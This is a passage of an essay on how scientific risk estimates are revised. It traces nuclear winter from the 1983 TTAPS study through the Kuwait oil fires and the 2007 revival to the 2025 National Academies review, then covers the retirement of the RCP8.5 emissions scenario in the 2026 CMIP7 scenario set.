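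### What could change anyone's mind?

After Asilomar, biologists could test whether a weakened gut bacterium survived in people, and both sides had reason to care about the answer. Critics and defenders of gain-of-function research have not agreed in advance to accept the result of any comparable test. Both sides expect a typical year to pass without an escape. Even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate of the risk, 14 laboratories would have an 87% chance of working for a decade without causing a pandemic, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against their estimate.

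Infections among laboratory workers are more frequent than pandemics, so they would be a better test. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-containment laboratories do not routinely test staff who have no symptoms. If many laboratories did so and published the results, they would learn how many infections go unnoticed. Fouchier's large reductions for drugs and quarantine depend on that number. A few silent infections in well-equipped laboratories would refute his estimate of one infection in a million years. Thousands of laboratory-years of regular testing without one would count heavily against the 0.2% rate.

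Better accident reporting would help too. The current NIH guidelines require reports of significant accidents only from institutions that do recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA research. In August, the NIH (2026) proposed to extend its rules to unmodified human pathogens and to require a report of any incident at the two highest biosafety levels, including potential exposures. If the NIH also recorded how many hours people spend on each kind of work, both sides could calculate the first link from the same figures.

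## Why did nuclear winter shrink, and why did it return?

Nobody can run an experiment to see how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could make the northern continents about 30°C colder. By 1990 they expected an average drop of roughly 10 to 20°C. In 2007 two of the five and several new colleagues argued that even a small war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet for years. Better climate models account for much of both revisions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how cities burn, which can't be determined with a climate model.

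### From targets to harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) starts the chain of events that leads to nuclear winter with how many warheads explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. The explosions start fires, which burn whatever fuel the targets contain. Some of the fuel becomes smoke, and some of the smoke is soot, or black carbon. The fires' heat carries the smoke upward, and how high it rises largely determines how long it lasts. Rain usually clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 13 km over the northern mid-latitudes, there is almost no rain, and fine particles can stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the Earth's own heat escape, so the ground cools. Crops then fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

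The amount of smoke is a product of four numbers:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × fraction of fuel that becomes smoke × fraction of smoke that rain does not remove at once

Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a review that appeared in *Physics Today* in September 1985, set out the values behind the 1983 calculation.

| | Area burned (km²) | Fuel burned (g/cm²) | Becomes fine smoke | Survives the first rain | Smoke (million metric tons) |
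|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
| City centers | 12,000 | 10 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

The smoke totals 210 million tons, and smoldering fires brought the 1983 figure to about 225 million. Spread over the Northern Hemisphere, 210 million tons has an absorption optical depth of 1.6. A layer with optical depth x lets through a fraction e^-x of the light, so about 20% would reach the ground with the sun directly overhead. With the sun 60 degrees from overhead, light would cross twice as much smoke and only 4% would get through.

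None of the four inputs was well known. Levi and Rothman combined the values they considered plausible and got totals ranging from 4 million to 318 million tons of smoke. Four million tons would let through about 97% of overhead sunlight, while 318 million tons of the blackest smoke would let through less than 1%.

### Thirty degrees colder

A Swedish environmental journal asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen for an article on nuclear war and the atmosphere. He and John Birks, also an atmospheric chemist, expected to write about damage to the ozone layer. According to the sociologist of science Brian Martin, their model showed little damage because warheads had become smaller since the 1950s. They then happened to think about fires, and quick calculations suggested that the smoke would cause "twilight at noon". Their 1982 paper did not estimate how cold it would get.

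Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon known by their initials as TTAPS, did that in *Nuclear winter* (1983). They had studied Martian dust storms and volcanic eruptions. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) wrote that the group's method had correctly estimated the cooling after real eruptions, usually a fraction of a degree.

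Their baseline was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tons of TNT. Their one-dimensional climate model represented the whole hemisphere as a single column of air above dry land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. In that column, the temperature fell by about 30°C within 20 days and was still below normal a year later. Across many simulated wars, land temperatures reached −15 to −25°C. Smoke caused most of the cold, and dust from ground-level explosions prolonged it.

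TTAPS estimated that including oceans, which its model left out, would make the temperature drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts. But the abstract gave only the figures for dry land, and most people repeated those. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a policy article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) mentioned that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety", along with some effects that would make matters worse. A margin of safety makes sense when deciding how many bombs to keep, but including one in a published estimate meant that any later, more accurate figure would look like a retreat.

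### The hundred-megaton threshold

The most quoted claim in the 1983 TTAPS paper was also its weakest. The claim was that only about 100 megatons, exploded over cities, could produce months of subfreezing temperatures. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan described a "very rough threshold" at a few hundred explosions over cities, beyond which the effects would rapidly become severe, and urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals below it.

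The 100-megaton case used 1,000 bombs and assumed they fell only on the most densely built parts of cities. Levi and Rothman estimated that the fires would cover a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. For this case alone, TTAPS also doubled the fuel loading and the share of each city that counted as center, and more than doubled the fraction of fuel that became lasting smoke. Together these changes increased the smoke nearly tenfold.

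With the baseline assumptions, the same attack would have produced about 14 million tons of smoke. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, soon simulated about that much smoke in a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures dropped a few degrees in a few places. Martin reports that later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. The idea had appealed to people partly for political reasons, since a threshold gives disarmament a target number.

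### Publicity before publication

*Parade*, with a circulation of about 30 million, published Sagan's article at the end of October 1983. A conference in Washington began the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. On what he called "the Halloween preceding 1984", Sagan told the audience he wished nuclear winter were only a ghost story (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). The technical paper came out in *Science* on December 23, as *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Reason's critical account of the campaign, pointed out.

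Almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a closed meeting in April. According to Michael MacCracken, a Livermore climate scientist whom Martin cites, reviewers' comments on the draft led TTAPS to correct a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke, and TTAPS also changed the baseline war from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes canceled out, so the predicted climate stayed the same. This shows how much freedom the choice of war gave TTAPS over the result, though it need not mean that anyone was aiming for a particular answer.

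Martin attributes the reception of nuclear winter largely to the peace movement, which was strong in the early 1980s. In the mid-1970s, when the movement was weak, scientists had warned that nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer, but newspapers paid comparatively little attention.

Governments used nuclear winter to support policies they already had. The Soviet Union cited it against American ideas of limited nuclear war. President Reagan cited it in favor of missile defense, and the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for deterrence. Scouras and colleagues found no clear evidence that it changed any country's nuclear strategy.

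Politics also made the scientists worse at answering critics. In 1986 Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, wrote that nuclear winter was conjecture advertised as fact. TTAPS defended their results, but Turco also dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant with no peer-reviewed work. Martin found several errors in that description. The dismissal also left unanswered Seitz's reasonable complaint that the assumptions leaned toward the worst case.

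Martin thinks the two sides disagreed about what anyone had to prove. TTAPS and their allies wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, while critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both aims are legitimate, but people with different aims can each feel vindicated by the same range of smoke estimates.

### From winter to autumn

Modelers improved the climate calculation quickly. Three-dimensional models could simulate the movement of smoke, the warming of continental edges by the oceans, and a war starting in a chosen month. In Livermore's simulation of a July war, land beneath the thickest smoke cooled by 30 to 35°C, but temperatures hardly changed over large areas. After about a month, the patches of smoke had merged into a fairly even layer. A summer war did far more harm than a winter one because there is less sunlight to block in winter.

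Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research had produced some of the first three-dimensional modeling results, which seemed to support TTAPS. By 1986 they were finding summer temperature drops of roughly 10 to 15°C over northern mid-latitude land. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a vanishingly low probability. They suggested that the likely result was closer to a nuclear autumn.

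Thompson and Schneider, who had helped to make the case for nuclear winter, published this downward revision in the same journal as Sagan's policy article. They objected when others treated it as a refutation, and with good reason, because crops can fail without freezing weather. Sagan had written in 1983 that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. A July like the one in Thompson and Schneider's model would therefore be catastrophic for farming, even though the cooling was less than half the headline figure.

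An international scientific review in the mid-1980s concluded that a nuclear war might kill more people outside the warring countries than in them, mainly through hunger. Estimates of the cooling had shrunk, but the main expected cause of death had also changed from cold to famine. Anyone who followed only the temperature estimates would have overestimated how much the danger had shrunk.

TTAPS published their own restatement in 1990, which Browne (1990) reported in *The New York Times* as a retreat, under the title *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. The new paper and another study from that period gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C. But the 1983 paper already contained most of this revision. Applying its own allowances for the oceans to its 30°C drop gives a drop of 21°C in the middle of continents and 9°C near coasts.

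One finding from the 1980s, however, strengthened the case for nuclear winter. Researchers at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, worked with Toon on a model in which sunlight heated the smoke. The warm smoke rose, in places from below 5 km to between 15 and 25 km, above the clouds whose rain would have removed it. Twenty days after a July war, ten times as much smoke remained as in a simulation without this effect. For a January war, about three times as much remained. This self-lofting later became the basis for the scenario's return.

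### Smoke over Kuwait

The 1991 Gulf War provided a natural experiment. In January, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned on American television that the smoke might rise into the upper atmosphere and harm harvests across South Asia. He compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, after which New England had snow in June. S. Fred Singer, a physicist who had criticized nuclear winter, said on the same program that the smoke would stay at about 3,000 feet and that rain would wash it out within days.

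Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and the last fires burned until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through the smoke that spring and reported the results in *Science* in 1992. Over parts of the Persian Gulf, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight. But it was less abundant and less black than expected, stayed mostly below about 6 km, and did not last long, so they concluded that its global effect was probably insignificant.

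Sagan conceded the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), in a passage about his own mistakes. He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and temperatures over the Gulf had dropped by 4 to 6°C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared". Singer had underestimated how high the smoke would rise but was right about the outcome.

The fires were clear evidence against Sagan's forecast for Kuwait but weaker evidence about cities. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tons of soot a day, and at that rate the wells would have needed four years to produce the 5 million tons in the later India–Pakistan scenario. A burning city would release its share within hours or days. The wells were also separate fires scattered across the desert, whereas a firestorm is a single mass fire that draws in wind from all sides and sends up one powerful column of smoke. We would expect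 smoke from scattered wells to stay low even if city smoke would rise into the stratosphere, so the likelihood ratio is not far from 1.

That defense would be more convincing if Sagan had offered it before his forecast failed. He had used similar reasoning about rising smoke to predict harm from the Kuwait oil fires, and supporters could later point to differences he had not treated as decisive. The failure should have reduced confidence in anyone's ability to predict how high smoke will rise, including smoke from burning cities.

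### Dropped without being refuted

In the eight years after the TTAPS paper, more than 25 researchers in four countries produced 11 comprehensive studies, according to Scouras and colleagues. By 1994 significant publications had essentially stopped, and they did not resume until 2007.

Scouras and colleagues attribute the silence on nuclear winter mostly to the end of the Cold War. A large nuclear war seemed improbable, the United States and Russia were reducing their arsenals, and agencies moved their research money elsewhere. Officials also disliked the available remedies. Disarmament seemed impractical, and many in the Pentagon did not want to change their targets because of an unproven effect. Doubts about the science and about Sagan's motives gave them an easy reason to ignore the issue.

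None of this refuted the scenario. The specialists at Falmouth had largely ruled out an epidemic of laboratory gut bacteria, but by 1994 nobody had shown that smoke from burning cities would stay low in the atmosphere or that crops would survive it. A large war had become less likely, which was a good reason to worry less, but that risk can rise again. The advocates had not retired the scenario either, though most had stopped publishing on it.

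### Five million tons of soot

Toon and Turco returned to the subject in 2007 with Alan Robock, a climatologist who had also worked on it in the 1980s. They considered a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs about the size of Hiroshima's, with a total yield of 1.5 megatons, less than a thousandth of the TTAPS baseline. They estimated that the fires would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In their climate model, sunlight then lifted the soot higher, the global average temperature fell by 1.25°C for several years, and rainfall fell by about 10%.

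The 1.25°C cooling is an average that includes the oceans, so it is not directly comparable with the larger figures from 1983, which were for land. It slightly exceeds the cooling after Tambora and would last longer.

Livermore's model in the 1980s showed little effect from about three times as much smoke. It had only two layers for the lower atmosphere and could not track soot far into the stratosphere. In 2007, scientists could simulate a decade of changes in the whole atmosphere and the oceans.

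The same group also re-examined a war between the United States and Russia. In its model, 150 million tons of soot lowered the average global temperature by 7 to 8°C, and it was still 4°C below normal after ten years. A different climate model gave similar results in 2019. TTAPS had predicted deep cold lasting months, whereas the new simulations showed cold lasting years. In *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to harvests and estimated that famine could kill more than 5 billion people after such a war, and more than 2 billion after an India–Pakistan war larger than the one modeled in 2007.

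These studies share an assumption about fuel. Toon and colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 km², as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from the number of people living there. A hundred such fires cover 1,300 km², so 5 million tons of soot comes to about 0.4 grams per square centimeter. If 2 to 4% of the fuel becomes soot that survives the rain, the fires must burn 10 to 20 grams of fuel per square centimeter. TTAPS had used 10 grams for city centers and much less elsewhere. South Asian city centers are crowded, so the larger amount is possible, but the estimate is not based on a survey of those cities.

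### Does the smoke get high enough?

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos studied the same war with the same climate model as Michael Mills's earlier team, which had found cooling that reached 1.6°C after five years. Reisner's team found small effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation. They simulated the fire itself instead of assuming where the soot would start. Their fires made roughly 3.7 million tons of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but only about 0.2 million tons rose into the stratosphere.

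The Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in a suburban part of Atlanta. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that this area was a poor stand-in for the dense cities of India and Pakistan. With more fuel, they argued, the separate fires would merge into a firestorm and carry the soot much higher.

A team at Livermore then published its own simulations in 2020. In these simulations, the smoke rose higher than earlier studies had suggested, and the climate effects were larger than those Los Alamos had found. But the cooling ended sooner than in the work of Mills and colleagues. The team also varied the amount of fuel to see how that affected the smoke's height.

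Fuel density explains more of the disagreement than any other input, because a denser city makes more soot and also burns hotter, and a hotter fire can lift the soot above the rain. Doubling the fuel can therefore much more than double the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Near the point where a firestorm forms, a modest difference in assumptions can change the predicted result from a few weeks of dirty air to years of cooling.

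The historical evidence does not establish where that point is. Levi and Rothman report that firestorms developed in about 5% of the firebombing raids of the Second World War, and that the smoke over Hamburg rose to an estimated 13 km. Hiroshima also had a firestorm. A nuclear explosion ignites a large area almost at once, which makes a mass fire more likely than in a conventional raid. However, modern concrete buildings may burn less readily than the wooden houses of 1945.

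Researchers have used forest fires to test a later step in the nuclear winter argument, in which sunlight heats soot and makes smoke rise higher into the stratosphere. In August 2017, intense fires in British Columbia sent about 0.3 million tons of smoke into the lower stratosphere. Satellites tracked the smoke as it rose from 12 km to 23 km over two months, and it remained detectable for more than eight months. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), writing in *Science*, could reproduce the rise by assuming that about 2% of the smoke was soot heated by sunlight.

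This was a success for the nuclear winter researchers. Modelers had predicted self-lofting in the 1980s, decades before satellites observed it on this scale, so the idea was more than an ad hoc way to rescue the scenario. The observation shows that sunlight can lift smoke once it is near or in the stratosphere. Robock's group and Los Alamos disagree about how much smoke from a burning city would get that far, and the observation doesn't settle that.

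### Weapons laboratories and disarmament money

Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that institutional interests explain much of the split. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually find severe effects, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore usually stress the uncertainty. Ross says these laboratories benefit from a strategy that depends on being able to strike first. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not work with the university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' results from conferences and publications.

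The complaint about cooperation is persuasive, but the larger pattern has exceptions. Los Alamos scientists helped to discover self-lofting, which made nuclear winter more plausible, and Livermore's 2020 study found larger effects than Los Alamos had in 2018. Funders on the other side have interests too. According to Scouras and colleagues, government agencies paid for most of the work in the 1980s, while later funders included the Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, a Swiss government task force on disarmament and Open Philanthropy. Several papers from the revival end with calls to abolish nuclear weapons. Funders' interests are a reason to check the assumptions about fuel more carefully, but they are not evidence of how much fuel there is.

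### What the National Academies asked for

Congress ordered an independent review in its defense bill for 2021, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published it on June 25, 2025, as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee examined each step in the causal chain from nuclear war to its environmental effects. It did no modeling of its own and mostly avoided ruling on which studies were right.

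It judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". Uncertainty was greatest about fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Researchers know far less about the fuel in cities than in forests. They also don't know how well rubble burns, how much soot urban fires emit or how much of that soot rain would remove. Levi and Rothman had asked for better data on most of these questions forty years earlier.

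The committee also thought that earlier studies had often assumed too large a war, and that a country would more realistically use about half its stockpile than all of it. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the launch that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, while for smaller wars it would depend on the circumstances. This leaves open whether a war between India and Pakistan would have global effects, as Robock's group claims but Los Alamos did not find.

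The main recommendation was a series of model comparisons like the ones climate scientists already use for global warming. Each group would simulate the same war with the same fuel, so any difference in the results would come from the models. Fire specialists would give climate specialists a high and a low estimate of the smoke, and climate specialists would in turn give crop modelers high and low estimates of their own results. If Los Alamos and Robock's group both simulated a dense city and a suburb, they could see how much of their disagreement disappeared.

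Comparing models won't expose a mistaken assumption about burning cities if all the models share it. The committee therefore also wanted new measurements of emissions from fires where houses meet woodland, and better maps of the burnable material in cities. A United Nations panel is preparing a study for publication in 2027, the organization's first on the subject since 1988. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study and that the United States abstained.

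Scouras and colleagues suggest using satellite images and surveys to estimate how much burnable material the buildings in likely target cities contain, which could narrow the most disputed input. If Karachi and Delhi hold 2 grams per square centimeter, the estimate of 5 million tons of soot would be far too high. A figure of 20 grams would support the estimate and make it much harder to defend using a suburb as a model for those cities.

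## Why did climate modellers drop their highest emissions scenario?

Since the 1990s, climate scientists have studied global warming with the kind of model comparison that the National Academies proposed for nuclear winter. Every six or seven years, groups around the world run the same scenarios through their models for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws on the results. In April 2026, the scientists who choose the scenarios published a new set that left out the very high emissions at the top of the old one. They called emissions that high implausible, and critics had been saying much the same for about a decade.

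### Two routes to 8.5 watts

An *emissions scenario* describes how much greenhouse gas people might emit in the coming decades, and what population, wealth, technology and policy would lead to those emissions. Energy and economic modellers work out the emissions, and climate modellers calculate their effects.

RCP8.5 began as a shortcut. In 2007 the IPCC wanted new scenarios that spanned the published research, but the energy modelers had no time to start from scratch, as the climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2026) recalls in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*. They picked four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) so that climate modelers could begin, and left the detailed social and economic stories for later. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that greenhouse gases would add to the climate by 2100.

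In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described a world that could produce that much. Population grows to about 12 billion, incomes rise slowly, technology improves only modestly and governments adopt no climate policies. Carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. When oil runs short, people make car fuel from coal.

Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reached a similar level from nearly opposite assumptions. *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)*, whose lead author was Elmar Kriegler, describes a world where population stays low, but people are rich, fossil fuels power rapid economic growth, and energy demand up to triples. Both scenarios need an enormous expansion of coal, so evidence against that expansion weakens both.

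### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The developers of RCP8.5 placed it at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, which assumed no new climate policy. This ranking did not mean it had a 10% chance of coming true. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that counting these scenarios cannot yield a probability, because nobody had designed them to be equally likely.

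Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the future to expect if nobody acted. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. But the builders had helped to create the confusion. Riahi and colleagues, who built RCP8.5, had called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", as Kummer (2015), an early critic, pointed out.

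Having only four pathways made it easier to mistake RCP8.5 for business as usual. A 2020 article on coral reef research, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, describes the three lower pathways as futures in which countries cut emissions and RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" future in which they don't. Yet some published baseline scenarios without any climate policy had emissions as low as RCP4.5, the second-lowest pathway.

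The label affected results as well as wording. A South Korean study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, treated RCP8.5, with 4.8°C of warming, as the outcome if current emissions continued. It compared this with 2.8°C under RCP4.5 to estimate what policy could achieve. If the world was never heading for 4.8°C, part of the benefit estimated this way comes from the choice of baseline.

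### The objections and the defense

Modelers had estimated future coal production from all the coal thought to lie underground, much of which may never be worth mining. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) argued that this had biased energy projections since the 1970s, that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely", and that its successor should not be a priority for research.

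The criticism reached a much wider audience in January 2020, when *Nature* published *Emissions*, a comment by climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters. They urged other researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had leveled off, so the pathway looked less plausible every year. Both wanted emissions cut, and they wrote that the need for cuts did not depend on the prospect of 5°C of warming.

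Some colleagues worried about who else would use the argument. Michael Mann objected on the day the comment appeared, in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. Schmidt was calmer in *BAU wow wow* (2020). He was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", but thought that this alone would be "not very substantive".

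Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy made the main evidence-based defense of RCP8.5. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* reports that they found total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario. They also considered it the best match for current and stated policies until mid-century.

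The match was real, but it was weak evidence about emissions in 2100. Power stations and factories last for decades, so even very different pathways stay close together at first, and the first fifteen years of RCP8.5 came before most of its coal boom. Someone who expected lower emissions later in the century would also have expected emissions near that level in 2020. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger case when they argued that people planning for 2050 need a scenario that fits the next few decades. But they also called the pathway's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible", which the match did not support.

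In 2021 the IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low. Sarofim and colleagues later estimated it using 10,000 emissions paths based on experts' estimates of future population, growth and technology. Only about three of the 10,000 had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. The chance of reaching 8.5 watts per square metre by then was much larger, at about 0.5%, because forests and oceans might absorb less carbon than expected. By 2150 it rose to about 7%. Estimates of such unlikely outcomes depend heavily on what the experts could imagine, but they show a small chance of reaching 8.5 watts even if emissions stay below those in SSP5-8.5.

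### What replaced it

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues called the old high emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their one-sentence explanation cites the 2020 *Nature* comment. They defined "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, admitted that this was a subjective judgment, and assigned no probabilities.

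They proposed seven scenarios, and other modelers then worked out the detailed emissions. The table uses the final data. Hausfather (2026) analyzed these data in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* by running the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion metric tons) | Warming by 2100, central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
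| SSP5-8.5 (old top case) | Coal-heavy growth without climate policy | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then a fall to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium emissions until 2040, then a fall to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
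| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more, then people remove CO2 on a huge scale | 384 | 1.7°C |

The new top case has half the emissions of the old one but only about 30% less warming, partly because both warming figures include the roughly 1.4°C that has already happened. Van Vuuren and colleagues had expected slightly more warming, "almost 3.5 °C", with emissions in 2100 about a third above today's. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of RCP8.5 at the American Enterprise Institute, counted 7,380 billion tons in the old top case, 4,349 in the preliminary April version and 3,438 in the final July version, according to CEI's *RCP8.5*. His totals differ somewhat from Hausfather's, but both put the new top case's emissions at about half the old one's.

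Even the new High scenario requires international cooperation to collapse, countries to abandon their climate policies and renewables to stop getting cheaper. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it is not business as usual. In it, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves contain, though less than the estimated total underground. Pielke therefore objects that the scenario still depends on a return to coal.

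The same committee also raised the low end of its emissions range, because emissions did not start falling rapidly in 2020 as the old lowest scenario had assumed. As a result, no scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. A group that only wanted to make climate change look less serious, or to keep the Paris Agreement's most ambitious target looking easy, would not have made this change.

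### Never likely, or no longer likely?

Pielke announced at the end of April that RCP8.5 was "officially dead". In his view, it had been implausible from the start because it required five times the world's proven coal reserves, so a large body of research rested on a future that was never going to happen. In May, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

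The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, uses scenarios from a committee of the World Climate Research Programme. The committee had changed its view of how much people will emit. It did not suggest that climate models had misjudged the effect of a given amount of carbon dioxide.

Hausfather and colleagues answered both Pielke and Trump by arguing that RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome and that the world had also made real progress. To separate the effect of progress from that of the extreme starting point, they looked at where energy modelers had thought the world was heading without new policies. The average baseline in a large IPCC database led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C in the preliminary version of the Medium scenario. Progress therefore accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium, and the other 1.0°C comes only from having started with an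 extreme case.

They conceded that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Their method also has the weakness Sarofim and colleagues had identified, since neither an average nor a percentile of published scenarios is a probability. Some of those baselines already included cheaper clean energy, which would make the estimate of progress slightly too low.

Better evidence comes from organizations that repeated the same forecast over time. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. That drop is hard to explain without real changes in policy and technology, since the estimate need not have changed if RCP8.5 had simply been too high from the start. But even the 2015 estimate was far below RCP8.5, which supports Pielke's claim that the scenario started too high.

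The coal argument is strong but not decisive. Reserves include only what companies can profitably extract at today's prices, so they can grow when prices rise or mining improves. When RCP8.5 appeared, emissions had risen 30% in a decade and solar power was expensive. Hausfather and colleagues think a doubling of emissions was plausible then, but a tripling may never have been very plausible.

Solar power did not become cheap purely by luck. American government research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies and later Chinese investment all helped to lower its price. Warnings based on RCP8.5 may have encouraged some of this spending and so made the scenario less likely, but nobody has measured how much they contributed.

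### Replacement on a schedule

Schmidt dismissed talk of a retraction. He said that every round of CMIP needs scenarios that start from recent data, that the new set had been planned for years, and that "that is all there is to it". The schedule does explain why there was a new set, but not why its highest scenario was so much lower. According to Hausfather, the highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming when run through the same model. In the new set, the figure fell to 3.3°C because the committee had changed its mind about what was plausible.

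The schedule made that change of mind easy. Drexler and Berg each had to choose when to disown a warning, and critics could ask why they had waited. Climate modelers meet every few years to write new scenarios whether or not anyone was wrong, so a participant can vote for a lower highest scenario without admitting a mistake. Keywan Riahi, lead author of the 2011 description of RCP8.5, and Kriegler both sat on the steering committee listed by CMIP (2023), and both signed the paper that called such emissions implausible. Pielke points out in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that many of the same researchers have been at the center of three generations of scenarios. This preserved expertise, but it also meant that people were largely judging their own earlier work. The committee partly offset this by opening its drafts to outside reviewers.

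Nobody had to admit a mistake, so the committee could list what has changed in the world, in one sentence, without saying whether the old scenario had been a reasonable choice in 2011. Pielke, Trump and Hausfather each answered that question, and Trump's answer reached the most people.

Modelers also update the scenarios slowly. Nine years passed between Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper and the replacement. Modelers finalized the previous set of scenarios between 2015 and 2017 using data that ended in 2015, so several of the years it projected had already passed when the climate simulations finished. Planning for the new set began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, and the paper describing it was published sixteen months after submission. Schmidt calls a decade per update "way too long" and thinks annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority.

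Climate modelers had little reason to drop the scenario quickly, because their models respond to greenhouse gases regardless of the assumptions about what produced them. High emissions also make climate effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. The delay mattered more to people who used the scenarios outside climate modeling. Schmidt reports that consultants and banks treated the scenarios as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed a particular one was the most likely.

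CEI, a free-market group that opposes much climate regulation, says tens of thousands of peer-reviewed studies used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, but it doesn't separate them by how they used the scenarios. A study of how 4°C of warming affects crops remains useful whichever scenario produced the warming. The IPCC could average its models' results at 4°C only because enough of them reached that level under SSP5-8.5. A study that estimates the damage expected by 2100 without climate policy is much harder to defend, because both the date and the baseline depend on the assumed emissions.

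Some of the old results may still apply, but to a later date. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that under the new High scenario, the warming once projected for 2100 would arrive around 2150. Hausfather gives that scenario about a 60% chance of passing 4°C of warming by then.

Climate modelers began running the new scenarios in spring 2026, and researchers who study floods, harvests and disease cannot redo their work until those runs are done. The next IPCC report is due in 2028 or 2029, and Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little time for new studies of impacts.

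## What makes advocates admit or avoid a revision?

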